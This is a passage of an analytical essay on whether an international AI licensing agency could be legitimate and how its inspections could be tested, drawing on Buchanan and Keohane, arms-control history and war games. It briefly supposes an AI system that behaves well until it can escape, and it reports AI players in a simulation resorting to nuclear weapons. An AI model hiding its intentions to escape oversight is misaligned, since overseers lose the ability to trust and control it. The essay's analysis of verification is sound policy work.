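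The first of three substantive conditions is *minimal moral acceptability*, which means that the institution doesn't persist in violating the least controversial human rights, including physical security, liberty and subsistence. This condition is deliberately undemanding. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which is assigning a duty to an institution just because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the job. If poorer members wanted the licensing agency to supply their hospitals with medical AI, its failure to do so would not make it illegitimate unless somebody could show that it had that duty.

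*Comparative benefit* starts from the idea that people accept global institutions for benefits they couldn't otherwise get. An institution's legitimacy is in doubt if some other institution would provide significantly greater benefits, is feasible, would not be too difficult or expensive to switch to, and is itself minimally acceptable. Being slightly less efficient than a rival doesn't matter. But if officials could easily make the institution much better and never do, outsiders may reasonably conclude that they are incompetent or don't care about its purpose.

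*Institutional integrity* concerns whether an institution does what it professes to do. Starting in the 1990s, the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell 64.2 billion dollars of oil to 248 companies to pay for food under sanctions, and 3,614 companies sold it humanitarian goods. More than half of these companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle, and the responsible UN bodies didn't follow their own oversight procedures. Buchanan and Keohane also cite research by Randall Stone, who found that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s relaxed its lending rules for countries with powerful patrons. The licensing agency would fail in a similar way if it approved runs by companies from the permanent members within a week and kept everyone else waiting for a year.

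These three conditions are what Rawls called counting principles, so an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of them it meets and the better it meets them. An institution that lacks integrity, for example, might still be legitimate if it protects people's basic rights and the alternatives are worse.

The remaining elements are the *epistemic virtues*, the features that let outsiders find out how an institution performs and contest its aims. The institution must produce reliable information about what it wants states to coordinate on. It must be transparent, in a usable form, to those who already hold it to account. It also needs broad transparency, which means that critics with no official role can get the information and use it to challenge the institution's goals and who gets to judge it. Accountability alone isn't enough. The World Bank, for example, has long answered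 to its largest donors, which ensures that it serves their interests but may do little for the people who live with its projects.

### Openness as a stand-in for measured effects

Buchanan and Keohane recognize that outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets the three substantive conditions, and they call this the problem of factual knowledge. A citizen of Ghana who wants to judge the WTO would need to know how it works, what it does in many policy areas, and what some other trade body would have done instead. WTO officials know far more than she does and may want to keep that advantage.

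Buchanan and Keohane propose looking at something easier to observe. It is hard to discover whether an institution breaks its own rules, but much easier to discover that it ignores requests for the documents that would settle the matter. If it keeps withholding such information, they presume that it is illegitimate. They borrow this reasoning from the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. A buyer can't see whether the engine is sound, but if the seller won't let a mechanic look at it, the buyer can infer that it probably isn't.

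An institution's refusal to open its files is stronger evidence that it is badly run than openness is that it is well run. Suppose (these figures are invented) that 10 per cent of well-run institutions and 60 per cent of badly run ones refuse, and that an observer initially thinks an institution is equally likely to be either. If it refuses, she should be about 86 per cent confident that it is badly run. If it opens its files and she has not yet read them, she should be about 69 per cent confident that it is well run, since 40 per cent of badly run institutions also open theirs. Openness becomes stronger evidence when somebody competent reads the files and finds nothing wrong.

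So the standard depends on people outside the institution whose interests differ from those of its officials, such as campaign groups, journalists, university researchers and scientific panels. Buchanan and Keohane describe how having many such outsiders gives officials a reason to behave well, because each outsider holds part of the truth and officials can't know when somebody will put the parts together. National legislatures can then punish the misconduct that comes to light. A clerk at the licensing agency who backdates an inspection report would have to worry that a satellite company has pictures of the site and a trade union has the guards' shift records.

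They accept that openness has drawbacks. Negotiators who bargain in public tend to take aggressive positions for the audience at home, and the talks may break down. The presumption in favour of transparency is therefore strong but can be rebutted, and the licensing agency's council could reasonably debate in private and publish its votes and reasons afterwards.

An open institution can still do harm. It might publish accurate figures every month showing that its licences delay useful medicines, and carry on as before. Publishing the figures makes the harm easier to contest, but whether anyone can stop it depends on who holds power over the institution. Openness can also favour those with the most time to use it. If the agency invited comments on a new threshold, ten companies with large legal departments might send thousands of pages, while a farmers' association in Malawi would probably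 send none. And if outsiders came to treat disclosure as the mark of a good institution, a bad one could hide an important file among 40,000 unimportant ones. Buchanan and Keohane partly anticipate these problems by requiring institutions to integrate and interpret the information and make it available at reasonable cost, but somebody still has to judge whether an institution has done so.

### Preventive force: making the forecasters accountable

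Sometimes outsiders lack the facts because the relevant events haven't happened yet. Buchanan and Keohane had already considered a case like this in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), which discusses attacks meant to stop a harm that is neither under way nor imminent. Waiting improves the evidence but makes it harder to act. Britain and France had better reason to regard Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but the threat would have been easier to avert in 1936. Advocates of the licensing agency object to waiting for a serious AI accident for the same reason.

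Buchanan and Keohane don't try to forecast which preventive wars would turn out well. They propose a procedure:

1. A government that wants to attack enters into a contract with a diverse group of states, as a condition of getting permission.
2. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council and agrees in advance to let an impartial body evaluate the action later.
3. After the action, that body examines whether the government's statements were accurate and its use of force proportionate. It also examines the statements of the states that opposed the action.
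4. Depending on the findings, sanctions fall on the states that intervened or on the states that stood in the way.

If the Council blocks the proposal, the government can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would have its own checks before and after the act.

Much of the ingenuity is in making the penalties enforceable. A powerful country might promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so it could place assets in escrow beforehand, an arrangement used in the 1981 agreements that ended the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran. A permanent member of the Security Council might veto the report on its own war, so the Council could decide in advance to treat votes on the report as procedural, which would exempt them from the veto. Governments also have a financial reason to seek approval. Other countries paid about 80 per cent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which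 the Council had authorised, while the United States was paying over 80 per cent of the cost of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Council had not authorised.

The procedure works something like a warranty on a used car. The buyer still can't see the engine, but a seller who must pay for repairs has a reason not to lie about it. Similarly, a government that privately doubts its evidence would hesitate to present it if an unfavourable report would cost it billions. A review could check claims like the chief justification for invading Iraq, that the country possessed weapons of mass destruction. Nine months after the invasion began, the United States had not shown that it did.

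But some of the claims behind a preventive war can't be checked even afterwards. Inspectors can find out whether a country had the weapons, but they can only guess whether its ruler would have used them. If prevention succeeds, a sceptic can always say that nothing would have happened anyway. So the review replaces only part of the forecast. There are moral objections too. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply in the same journal, disputes the claim that preventive force may be justified in some circumstances. One reason to share this doubt is that a careful procedure can't show that the people under attack have done anything that makes them fair targets.

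Refusing a licence is a much milder preventive action, and the agency could copy parts of the scheme. Before a refusal, its staff and the developer would each write down what they expected the model to be able to do. Members would put, say, a billion dollars in escrow to compensate developers whom the agency had refused without good evidence. When somebody later trained a comparable model under stricter conditions, an independent panel would compare both predictions with the result.

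This runs into a perverse incentive of the kind Buchanan looks for. If the agency approves a run and the model helps somebody build a weapon, the mistake will become public. If it refuses a run that would have been harmless, there is no model to examine, and nobody will learn of the mistake unless a similar model appears elsewhere. Officials who answer mainly for visible mistakes would therefore refuse too often. The comparison panel reduces this bias only to the extent that comparable models exist.

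The penalty for states that wrongly oppose action is also hard to transfer. States on the Security Council already belong to the body that would judge them. A government that stays out of the licensing agency because it thinks the danger is exaggerated has agreed to no review, and nobody can penalize it if it turns out to be wrong. The founders would have money in escrow, so in practice the scheme would hold only them to their forecasts, although it is intended to hold both sides.

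### Using the standard before there is a record

Because Buchanan and Keohane had working institutions in mind, some of the Complex Standard's wording makes sense only for those. An institution that hasn't opened can't *persist* in injustice or show a *pattern* of breaking its rules. Strictly speaking, the licensing agency can't have a right to rule until it exists, so a delegate has to convert the standard into a test of whether the agency would probably be legitimate, and of whether anyone could tell if it were not. Here is what that looks like for each element:

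| Element | What a delegate can check in the draft treaty | What only a record can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent of democratic states | Which democracies will sign, and how they can leave or reaffirm | Whether they go on consenting |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Whether any rule requires violating a basic right | How inspectors and officials behave |
| Comparative benefit | Whether the agency could plausibly make dangerous runs rarer | Whether it does, and by how much |
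| Institutional integrity | Whether a loophole defeats the stated goals | Whether staff follow their own procedures |
| Epistemic virtues | Duties to publish, access for outsiders, a way to revise the goals | Whether officials honour those duties |

The middle column is useful because it covers flaws that a reader can often spot in a treaty's text. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if its procedures predictably undermine its own goals. If the treaty exempted military sites from inspection, for instance, any government could escape the rules by fencing off a data centre and posting soldiers there, so a delegate could reject that draft without testing it first.

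Comparative benefit is the hard criterion to assess, because it depends on the alternatives as well as on the agency itself. In the earlier case, the agency would cut a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by a fifth, or 2 percentage points. Suppose it would also add 1 point through disasters of its own making, while a modest international standards body would cut the chance by 1 point and add nothing. Each would then reduce the chance by 1 point overall. If the agency would in fact add only half a point, it is better than the standards body by half a point, and if it would add a point and a half, it is worse by the same amount. Nobody can estimate these risks to within half a point. Transparency wouldn't help much, since the agency could publish every document it has without revealing what the standards body would have achieved.

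The comparison should also be stricter for a proposed institution than for an existing one. Buchanan and Keohane count stability and the costs of switching in favour of the existing institution, which is sensible when somebody wants to replace the WTO. For the licensing agency, these considerations favour the company policies and national laws it would replace. So before the agency exists, its advocates should have to argue that it would do significantly better than those arrangements, by enough to cover the cost of the change, and that no cheaper body would deliver most of the same benefit. Once it exists, a critic who wants to replace it would have to meet that burden instead, which is a reason to be careful about founding it.

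This standard is more demanding than Risse's two conditions, under which both the agency and the present arrangements could count as justified, but less demanding than proof. An advocate gives other governments a reason to support the agency by tracing how it would remove a cause of danger, answering the case for the standards body, and showing that outsiders would notice a failure. Those governments may still disagree about the numbers.

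### Disagreement that more information won't settle

When people disagree about an institution's purpose, Buchanan and Keohane call for continuing, informed deliberation about its goals. Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, argues that they mistake political conflict for a lack of knowledge. In his view, people mostly know enough about world order to have opinions, and they disagree about both ends and means.

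The agency illustrates his point. Suppose that after ten years everybody agrees that it prevented one serious accident, made the strongest models 30 per cent more expensive, and kept the two leading companies in the lead. The United States might call this a success, while a country that hoped to build its own AI industry might call it a disaster, even though neither is missing any information.

Schaffer also asks who receives the comparative benefit. An institution that reduces irregular migration might benefit governments in rich and poor countries but harm the migrants, and the Complex Standard doesn't specify how to weigh these effects against each other. He also finds it unclear whether democratic consent should count India and Iceland equally, or what follows when democracies disagree. He adds that deliberation has to end in a binding decision, which somebody has to make. In the licensing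 agency, ten governments decide under the council's two-thirds rule. The five permanent members can't block a change by themselves if the other ten all favour it, but they can with one ally. Another 45 member states have no seat, and their citizens can only read the files and publish criticism.

This criticism is good but perhaps a little unfair. Buchanan and Keohane do distinguish moral disagreement from uncertainty, and they require that outsiders be able to challenge who holds the institution to account. That requirement is political as well as informational. But they don't explain how a challenge leads to a change. A treaty drafter can fill part of this gap by specifying who may propose an amendment, which states vote on it, and whether states without a seat can force a vote.

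Schaffer suggests reading the standard as a list of values that institutions should promote, which often conflict and have to be balanced by political judgement. Choe makes a related objection, that such a list describes good governance without setting a threshold for legitimacy. If the licensing agency scored well on consent and badly on integrity, two honest readers could reach opposite verdicts. The standard does lack a threshold, but anyone deciding whether to endorse the agency has to compare it with other options anyway, and a list that shows where each option is weak is useful for that.

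Choe's other, more practical objection is that the standard contains little about fair dealing or impartial review, and no mechanism for enforcement. In the United States, laws against predatory lending and discrimination protect a poor customer who borrows from a bank, but a poor country that borrows from the World Bank has no comparable protection. Choe would make due process and formal equality conditions of legitimacy. For the agency, this would mean that a developer could appeal a refusal to judges who had no part in it, and that the same evidence would lead to the same decision in California and in Shenzhen. An advocate can add these conditions without giving up the rest of the standard, and a delegate can check for them in the draft because they are matters of procedure.

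A critic might go further and say that an agency could never have a right to rule if it gives strong states permanent seats and weaker states join for fear of losing access to chips. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, holds that international institutions can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds even if they are neither democratic nor the result of a free and fair agreement. This argument helps the licensing agency only if the agency works. An institution with unfair origins and unproven effects has very little basis for legitimacy, so the founders of an untried agency have reason to take more care over fair procedure than they would if it had a record.

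### An agency that has to keep secrets

The Complex Standard relies heavily on openness, but the licensing agency couldn't be fully open. Its files would describe how data centres protect models from theft, which steps towards designing a dangerous virus a model completed in testing, how inspectors look for hidden chips, and what companies plan to release next year. Publishing them would help thieves, terrorists and competitors.

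Secrecy of this kind weakens the used-car inference. In the earlier example, a refusal to open the files raised the observer's confidence that the institution was badly run from 50 to 86 per cent, because well-run institutions rarely refused. If half of the well-run institutions in this field have to refuse, a refusal raises that confidence only to about 55 per cent. The agency could cite security to hide incompetence, and outsiders would have almost no way to tell.

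A car buyer might accept a locked bonnet if an independent mechanic could inspect the engine and report back without revealing its design, but the buyer should choose the mechanic. Similarly, member states that have no permanent seat and no leading AI company could choose a small group of reviewers with security clearance to inspect the agency. The reviewers would see everything and publish their conclusions. Because members include rivals, each would worry that a reviewer might be a spy, so the reviewers might have to read the files inside the agency's building and leave without notes.

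Reviewers wouldn't need to read every file. If the agency decides 200 applications in a year and mishandles 20 of them, reviewers who pick 20 files at random have about an 89 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the mishandled ones. They have to pick the files themselves, and they need enough expertise to recognise a bad decision, which may be hard to find outside the companies under review.

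The agency could publish other information at little risk, including how many licences it granted and refused, how long each decision took, how many inspections it made in each country, and how every council member voted. These records would be enough to expose the kind of favouritism that Stone found at the International Monetary Fund. The agency could also release most files after a few years. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, test results from five years ago will describe models that many laboratories can already build. Some material, such as instructions for making a pathogen, would have to stay secret much longer.

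With these rules, the agency would still be less open than Buchanan and Keohane would like, but it would probably be open enough for their presumption to apply again, because it would have no innocent reason to refuse the cleared reviewers access. However, the reviewers would be checking the agency's conduct, and its files would not mention a data centre that the inspectors had never found.

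## Sorting a design's promises by what a trial could show

Reviewers can't learn about a hidden data centre from the agency's files, but testers could deliberately hide a few training runs and see whether the inspectors find them. No similar test could show whether the agency makes catastrophes rarer. A delegate who asks only whether the agency would work treats these as one question, so she should first list everything that would have to be true for it to work.

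### Five claims behind one promise

She can start from the main benefit, fewer catastrophes, and work backwards to what it requires. Inspectors have to be able to catch developers who train without a licence. Developers have to be able to afford the safety plans and the waiting, or they will press their governments to leave. Governments have to obey when the agency refuses a run they badly want, and refused runs mustn't move to a country outside the treaty. If all of this holds and the licence conditions make training safer, catastrophes should become rarer.

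| Claim | Evidence that would count | Who could gather it | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors can detect an unlicensed run | The share of planted runs they find, and how often they accuse innocent sites | Scientists from several member states | Months |
| Firms can bear the cost | Audited costs and delays from mock licence applications | Auditors and competition authorities | About a year |
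| Development does not move elsewhere | Chip shipments and new data centres outside the treaty, compared with earlier trends | Customs services, chipmakers, outside researchers | Two to five years after the rules bind |
| States comply when it hurts | What a government does when a rule blocks something it badly wants | The agency, intelligence services, historians | After the first serious dispute |
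| Catastrophes become rarer | The rate of catastrophes with and without the agency | Nobody, in practice | Centuries |

The times are rough judgements. Suppose the delegate gives the first four claims probabilities of 90, 90, 70 and 60 per cent. If the claims are independent, the probability that all four hold is 34 per cent. Excellent trials that raised her confidence in detection to 99 per cent would increase this only to 37 per cent, while good news about compliance that raised her confidence in it from 60 to 80 per cent would increase it to 45 per cent. So a lot of testing on the claim that is easiest to test may barely improve the case for the agency. But the claims aren't independent. A government that expects inspectors to catch it is more likely to comply, which makes detection tests more valuable than they would be if the claims were independent.

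### Making "inspectors can detect a run" precise

A claim is ready for testing when we can say which result would refute it. "Inspectors can detect an unlicensed run" doesn't meet this standard, because its supporters could point to a single lucky find. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what AI treaties can learn from arms control, Daley (2026) asks how large an undeclared run the monitors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. Speed matters because finding a run after the developer has trained and copied the model is too late to warn anyone. The delegate might therefore write that inspectors will find at least 90 per cent of undeclared runs above 10^27 operations before the runs are half finished.

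Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, separate three tasks: stopping forbidden work at the sites that inspectors monitor, making sure that new chips go only to those sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect known methods to be enough for the first two, although no treaty has yet used the proposals they assess. They are more worried about hidden chips. One program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common AI processor.

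Whether that gap matters depends on the threshold. If each H100 averages 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would need about eight years to reach 10^27 operations. But if the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, three years from now the same site could train an equally capable model in about one year. Inspectors who can't find sites below 10 megawatts might therefore be good enough when the treaty starts but not soon afterwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites, which would weaken any search that relies on size.

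Some of this evidence can be gathered without a treaty. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, locates data centres by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations in satellite images and reading building permits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has located sites that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but they don't publish their results. For many other methods there is only expert opinion so far. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, ranks 28 ways of checking on AI research by an "informal assessment" of costs and benefits.

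### What thirty successful tests prove

Suppose testers plant 30 violations and the inspectors find all of them. It is tempting to conclude that they miss nothing. But let *m* be the share of violations that they would miss in the long run. The chance of finding 30 out of 30 is then (1 − *m*)^30. To get an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence, we look for the value of *m* at which so good a result would happen by luck only 5 per cent of the time:

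(1 − *m*)^30 = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

The inspectors' miss rate may therefore still be as high as 9.5 per cent, the highest rate reasonably consistent with the result, though it may well be much lower. To bring this limit down to 1 per cent, the testers need *n* trials without a miss, where 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05. Since log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.07, *n* must be at least 299. At two weeks per trial, this would take one team of inspectors eleven and a half years, or ten teams about fourteen months. If the inspectors missed one of the original 30, the limit would rise to about 15 per cent.

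How low the limit has to be depends on who might cheat. A company that would gain 5 billion dollars from an unlicensed run and lose 20 billion if inspectors caught it should cheat only if its chance of escaping detection is above 80 per cent, so 30 successful tests are more than enough to deter it. A government that expects the run to decide a war might accept a 9.5 per cent chance of escaping detection.

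The calculation also depends on assumptions that could easily be false in a real trial, such as that the tests are independent. If the testers used three hiding methods ten times each, and each method always succeeds or always fails, the inspectors have in effect passed only three tests, and the limit is 63 per cent.

The other big assumption is that opponents don't adapt. Suppose one hiding method in twenty always beats the inspectors. If the testers choose methods at random, there is a 21 per cent chance that none of the 30 tests uses it, and the inspectors get a perfect score. A developer who knows about that method will use it every time, and the inspectors will miss it every time. Testers can reduce the problem by hiring a hostile team to choose the hiding places and letting it try again after each failure, though they can never be sure that the team has thought of everything. Daley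 recommends that the parties agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test, that separate groups repeat the tests, and that a panel with security clearance handle the sensitive ones.

The test should also include innocent sites, because inspectors who accused every site would pass a test made up only of violators. If inspectors visited 1,000 large data centres a year and wrongly accused 5 per cent of them, they would start 50 false disputes, some of them between nuclear powers.

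### Costs, relocation and compliance

Developers already know most of what a licence would cost them, but they have a reason to exaggerate, so mock applications would give better evidence. Several companies could prepare the safety plan and test results for runs they are planning anyway, while auditors record the hours and the delays. Waiting is probably the largest expense. A developer whose chips cost 2 billion dollars and last four years loses about 82 million dollars if they stand idle during a 60-day review, but much less if it can use them to serve customers in the meantime. A year of mock applications would show which happens more often. It wouldn't show how many new companies the rules would discourage, because only existing companies could take part.

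Inspections could also expose secrets. Daley warns that even summary reports to an inspector could, over time, reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but not across a whole treaty with a hostile state.

Relocation can be measured, for example by counting new data centres outside the likely membership. Outsiders such as Epoch AI could start recording these now to give later observers a baseline. Even before any data arrive, there is some reason to hope that relocation would be limited, because a developer that moves out of the agency's reach needs chips, whereas a company can avoid a tax with little more than paperwork. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one firm, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most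 advanced lithography machines. Members that controlled these firms could cut off a haven's supply of new chips, although the haven would keep the chips it already had.

Compliance that goes against a government's interests is much harder to test. A government that opens a data centre during a friendly exercise gives up very little, so its behaviour is almost no evidence of what it would do if it thought its rival was six months from a decisive lead. Years of compliance can mislead too. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for years under New START, the 2010 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, but Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the case.

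The delegate can still look for promises that a government planning to cheat would be reluctant to make. Examples are a national law that lets courts imprison people who train without a licence, money in escrow, or permission for inspectors to enter a military site at short notice. If a government refuses all of these, she learns something useful before she signs. A government that accepts them has more to lose by cheating, but it could still decide in a crisis to cheat anyway.

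### Why quiet years prove so little

The earlier example, in which the agency halved the yearly chance of catastrophe, was a hard one for any observer. Now suppose the agency either fails completely, leaving the chance at 1 per cent a year, or works brilliantly and cuts it to 0.1 per cent. An observer starts with even odds between the two. Five years pass without a catastrophe, which happens with the following probabilities:

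- If the rate is 1 per cent: 0.99^5 = 0.951
- If the rate is 0.1 per cent: 0.999^5 = 0.995

By Bayes' rule, the probability of the worse rate is now 0.951 / (0.951 + 0.995), or 48.9 per cent, so five years without a catastrophe have lowered it by only about one percentage point. The probability of going fifty years without one is 0.605 under the worse rate and 0.951 under the better rate, which still leaves a 38.9 per cent chance that the agency has failed. Lowering that chance to 5 per cent would take about 325 years. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, raising the chance of the worse rate from 50 to 91 per cent.

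Critics therefore can't fault the agency for having no successes to show. Members who review the treaty on a fixed date will learn more from the inspectors' test results than from the absence of disasters.

Even these small updates rest on generous assumptions. The observer assumes that the yearly chance is constant and that each year is independent of the last, but neither is likely because AI systems are getting more capable. In a scenario modelled by the economist Li Gan, discussed below, three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 months of an 18-month period of rapid progress, so somebody who watched the first 15 months would feel much safer than she was. The observer also assumes that nobody is waiting for a better opportunity. A terrorist group that needs one more generation of models, or an AI system that behaves well until it can escape, will produce quiet years under either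 rate.

Near misses are more frequent than catastrophes and therefore more informative. If ten serious warning accidents happened for every catastrophe, the two possible rates of such accidents would be 10 and 1 per cent a year, and five years without one would lower the chance that the worse rate is the true one to 38 per cent. But this inference holds only if the ratio stays at ten to one. If an agency punished companies for accidents, they might stop reporting them, and the agency would appear to be succeeding.

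### Simulations

When a trial can't test a claim, people can state their assumptions about governments and calculate what follows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) does this for a pause on frontier AI between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops alone, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

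If both countries pause, each has to worry that the other will secretly continue. The follower's catch-up time is also the time the leader has to react. But both countries keep buying computers during the pause, so a secret programme would move faster the later it started. By month 24, the catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.74. Shorter reaction times need more intensive monitoring to deter cheating. At month 18.9, the cost of the necessary monitoring exceeds what one of the countries gains from cooperating, and the countries can no longer sustain voluntary cooperation. If monitoring costs half as much, this happens at month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, cooperation never starts.

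The answer depends heavily on the payoffs Gan chose. The 18.9 months come from risks meant to represent what governments believe. With the scenario's own risks, which include a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If that chance is 25 per cent, cooperation ends almost immediately. Gan also assumes that findings of cheating are public and true, and leaves out renegotiation. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a simpler model of the same rivalry, both countries would grow most by cooperating, but sabotage is the better choice for each whatever the other does. Neither model is evidence about what Washington and Beijing would do.

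A simulation is more useful for identifying which facts to look for. The cost of monitoring makes a large difference in Gan's model, and a trial can measure it, unlike a government's courage in a crisis. The model also complicates the claim about relocation, since restraint can backfire even if nobody moves. If the leader alone caps its monthly risk while the follower races, the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe, ignoring the follower, falls from 75 to 65 per cent. But the world's chance of one rises from 80 to 97 per cent, because the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the world's chance falls to 29 per cent. Most of that gain disappears if the follower's programme continues after the leader has finished, so the delegate should consider what she expects the losing side to do.

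### War games

In a war game, or table-top exercise, people play governments in an invented crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three recent ones, which put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of cabinet ministers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model that the government had funded for large cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost its leverage over the first developer.

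The officials spent time arguing about whether the attacks were a national crisis because nobody had set a threshold beforehand. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. They also found it awkward to act against a company that the state had publicly backed, which is a small piece of evidence about compliance. To address these gaps, a drafter could define in advance which test results oblige the agency to stop a run, and give the agency its own evaluators.

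Predicting what governments would do is harder. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a scenario in which China starts a 200-billion-dollar programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, within 12 months. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to move faster or counter China's progress. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Their choices depended largely on beliefs they already held, so different players would probably have given different advice.

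The sample is also small. Even if all six groups had chosen to comply with a treaty, the method used for the inspectors would still allow that up to 39 per cent of such groups might refuse. Adding players to each group wouldn't help much, because people in the same room influence each other's decisions. Any conclusion also assumes that an official in a conference room behaves like a minister with a real rival.

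Some researchers use AI models as players so that they can run hundreds of games in hours. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The crisis stayed short of war in the first two versions, even after the designers gave one side extra nuclear weapons. When they told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the objective was responsible. They add that a thousand runs of one model will repeat its bias a thousand times, and that there are no nuclear wars to check the results against. Simulations of an AI licensing treaty have the same limits, so surviving 10,000 simulated crises is weak evidence for a treaty unless it also survives changes in the players, their goals and the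 rules.

### Historical analogies

Historical cases at least involve real governments under pressure. The licensing agency is usually compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three objections to this comparison: states don't agree about the dangers of AI as they did about those of nuclear weapons in 1957, AI is intangible software, and the IAEA itself failed. It answers the last objection by saying that most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards and monitoring compliance. However, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the IAEA's trouble with enforcement among the common criticisms.

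Both may be right about different claims. The software objection is weaker for the agency because inspectors would count chips and measure electricity, which are physical. The IAEA's record therefore gives some support to the claim about detection, but much less to the claim that states would comply when complying would harm their interests. A list of treaties that worked is also subject to a selection effect, because states sign the treaties they find tolerable, and the list leaves out those that the strongest powers would never have accepted.

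Daley uses history more cautiously. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the two numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much of that doubt a government could accept. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Daley calls the comparison with AI "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, and a country that hopes for a permanent lead in AI may see no reason to accept anything similar.

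The episode suggests that members should agree, before the first trial, on the miss rate they will accept. Otherwise a government that wants to stay out can respond to 30 successful tests by asking for 299. The episode doesn't show whether Beijing or Washington would obey the agency.

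## Running pilots

Governments didn't need a treaty to start work on telling explosions from earthquakes, a problem that had troubled the test-ban talks of 1963. In July 1976 the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva where governments negotiated arms agreements, set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide seismic network. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) credits the idea to two Swedish researchers, who had decided after an expert meeting in 1973 that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. More than 50 countries took part in the group's work over the next twenty years. According to North and Stead, in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, every report, procedure and test needed unanimous agreement. But countries could join without promising to stop testing nuclear bombs.

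### Three rehearsals for a test ban

The group ran three large tests of its network.

| Dates | Who took part | What they tried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | 37 countries, with data centres in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm | Sending short readings of each tremor by telex |
| April to June 1991 | 34 countries, 60 stations and four data centres | Sending full recordings as well, for 42 days |
| January 1995 to February 2000 | 45 countries after the first year and over 50 by the end, with one data centre | Monitoring the whole world every day |

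The first test used the telex network of the world's weather services, as *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* describes. Telex was too slow for full recordings, so each country sent only the time and strength of the signals its stations detected.

In 1991 four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, each compiled a list of events and compared it with the others every day. The group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) found that most of the system worked. Fewer than 2 per cent of 36,000 messages contained formatting errors. However, of the 65,000 signal readings, about a fifth arrived late, and analysts couldn't match more than half to any event. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final lists were reported by all four centres. North and Stead say that reconciling the four sets of results was so complex that the experts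 came to prefer a single centre.

This pilot was useful because the four-centre design had looked reasonable on paper. Suppose the licensing agency planned offices in Washington, Beijing and Brussels, each with the power to grant licences. If the three offices agreed on only 40 per cent of applications, developers would apply to the most lenient one. The founders would want to know this before the treaty fixed the number of offices.

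The third test had one centre, near Washington, which published a list of events within 48 hours of the end of each day. *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), by NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that helped to build the network, describes the first year. The organisers planned the evaluation before they began to build the system, and they gave the job to experts who understood the system but didn't operate it. In regions with enough stations, the network detected about as many events as theory predicted, which gave the experts some reason to trust the theory for regions that still had few stations. But recruiting countries was harder and took much longer than expected, and some needed money or technical help to take part.

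Running the system for five years also exposed faults that a short trial could easily have missed. The centre published lists of events for every day except 8 to 14 May 1995, when its database failed. China exploded a nuclear device underground on 15 May, the day after that gap. In 1996 two teams at the centre analysed the same data separately, and their lists differed mainly over events so weak that the network could barely detect them.

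The tests showed that countries can run a global monitoring network when they want to cooperate, and the drafters of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty based its verification system on the group's work. The tests showed much less about what happens when a country doesn't cooperate, because most of the recorded events were natural earthquakes and nobody was hiding anything. In 1991 the group admitted that it had not yet studied how to tell explosions from earthquakes, although it called this crucial. The data centre now calculates figures that help to rule out earthquakes, but governments decide what an event was.

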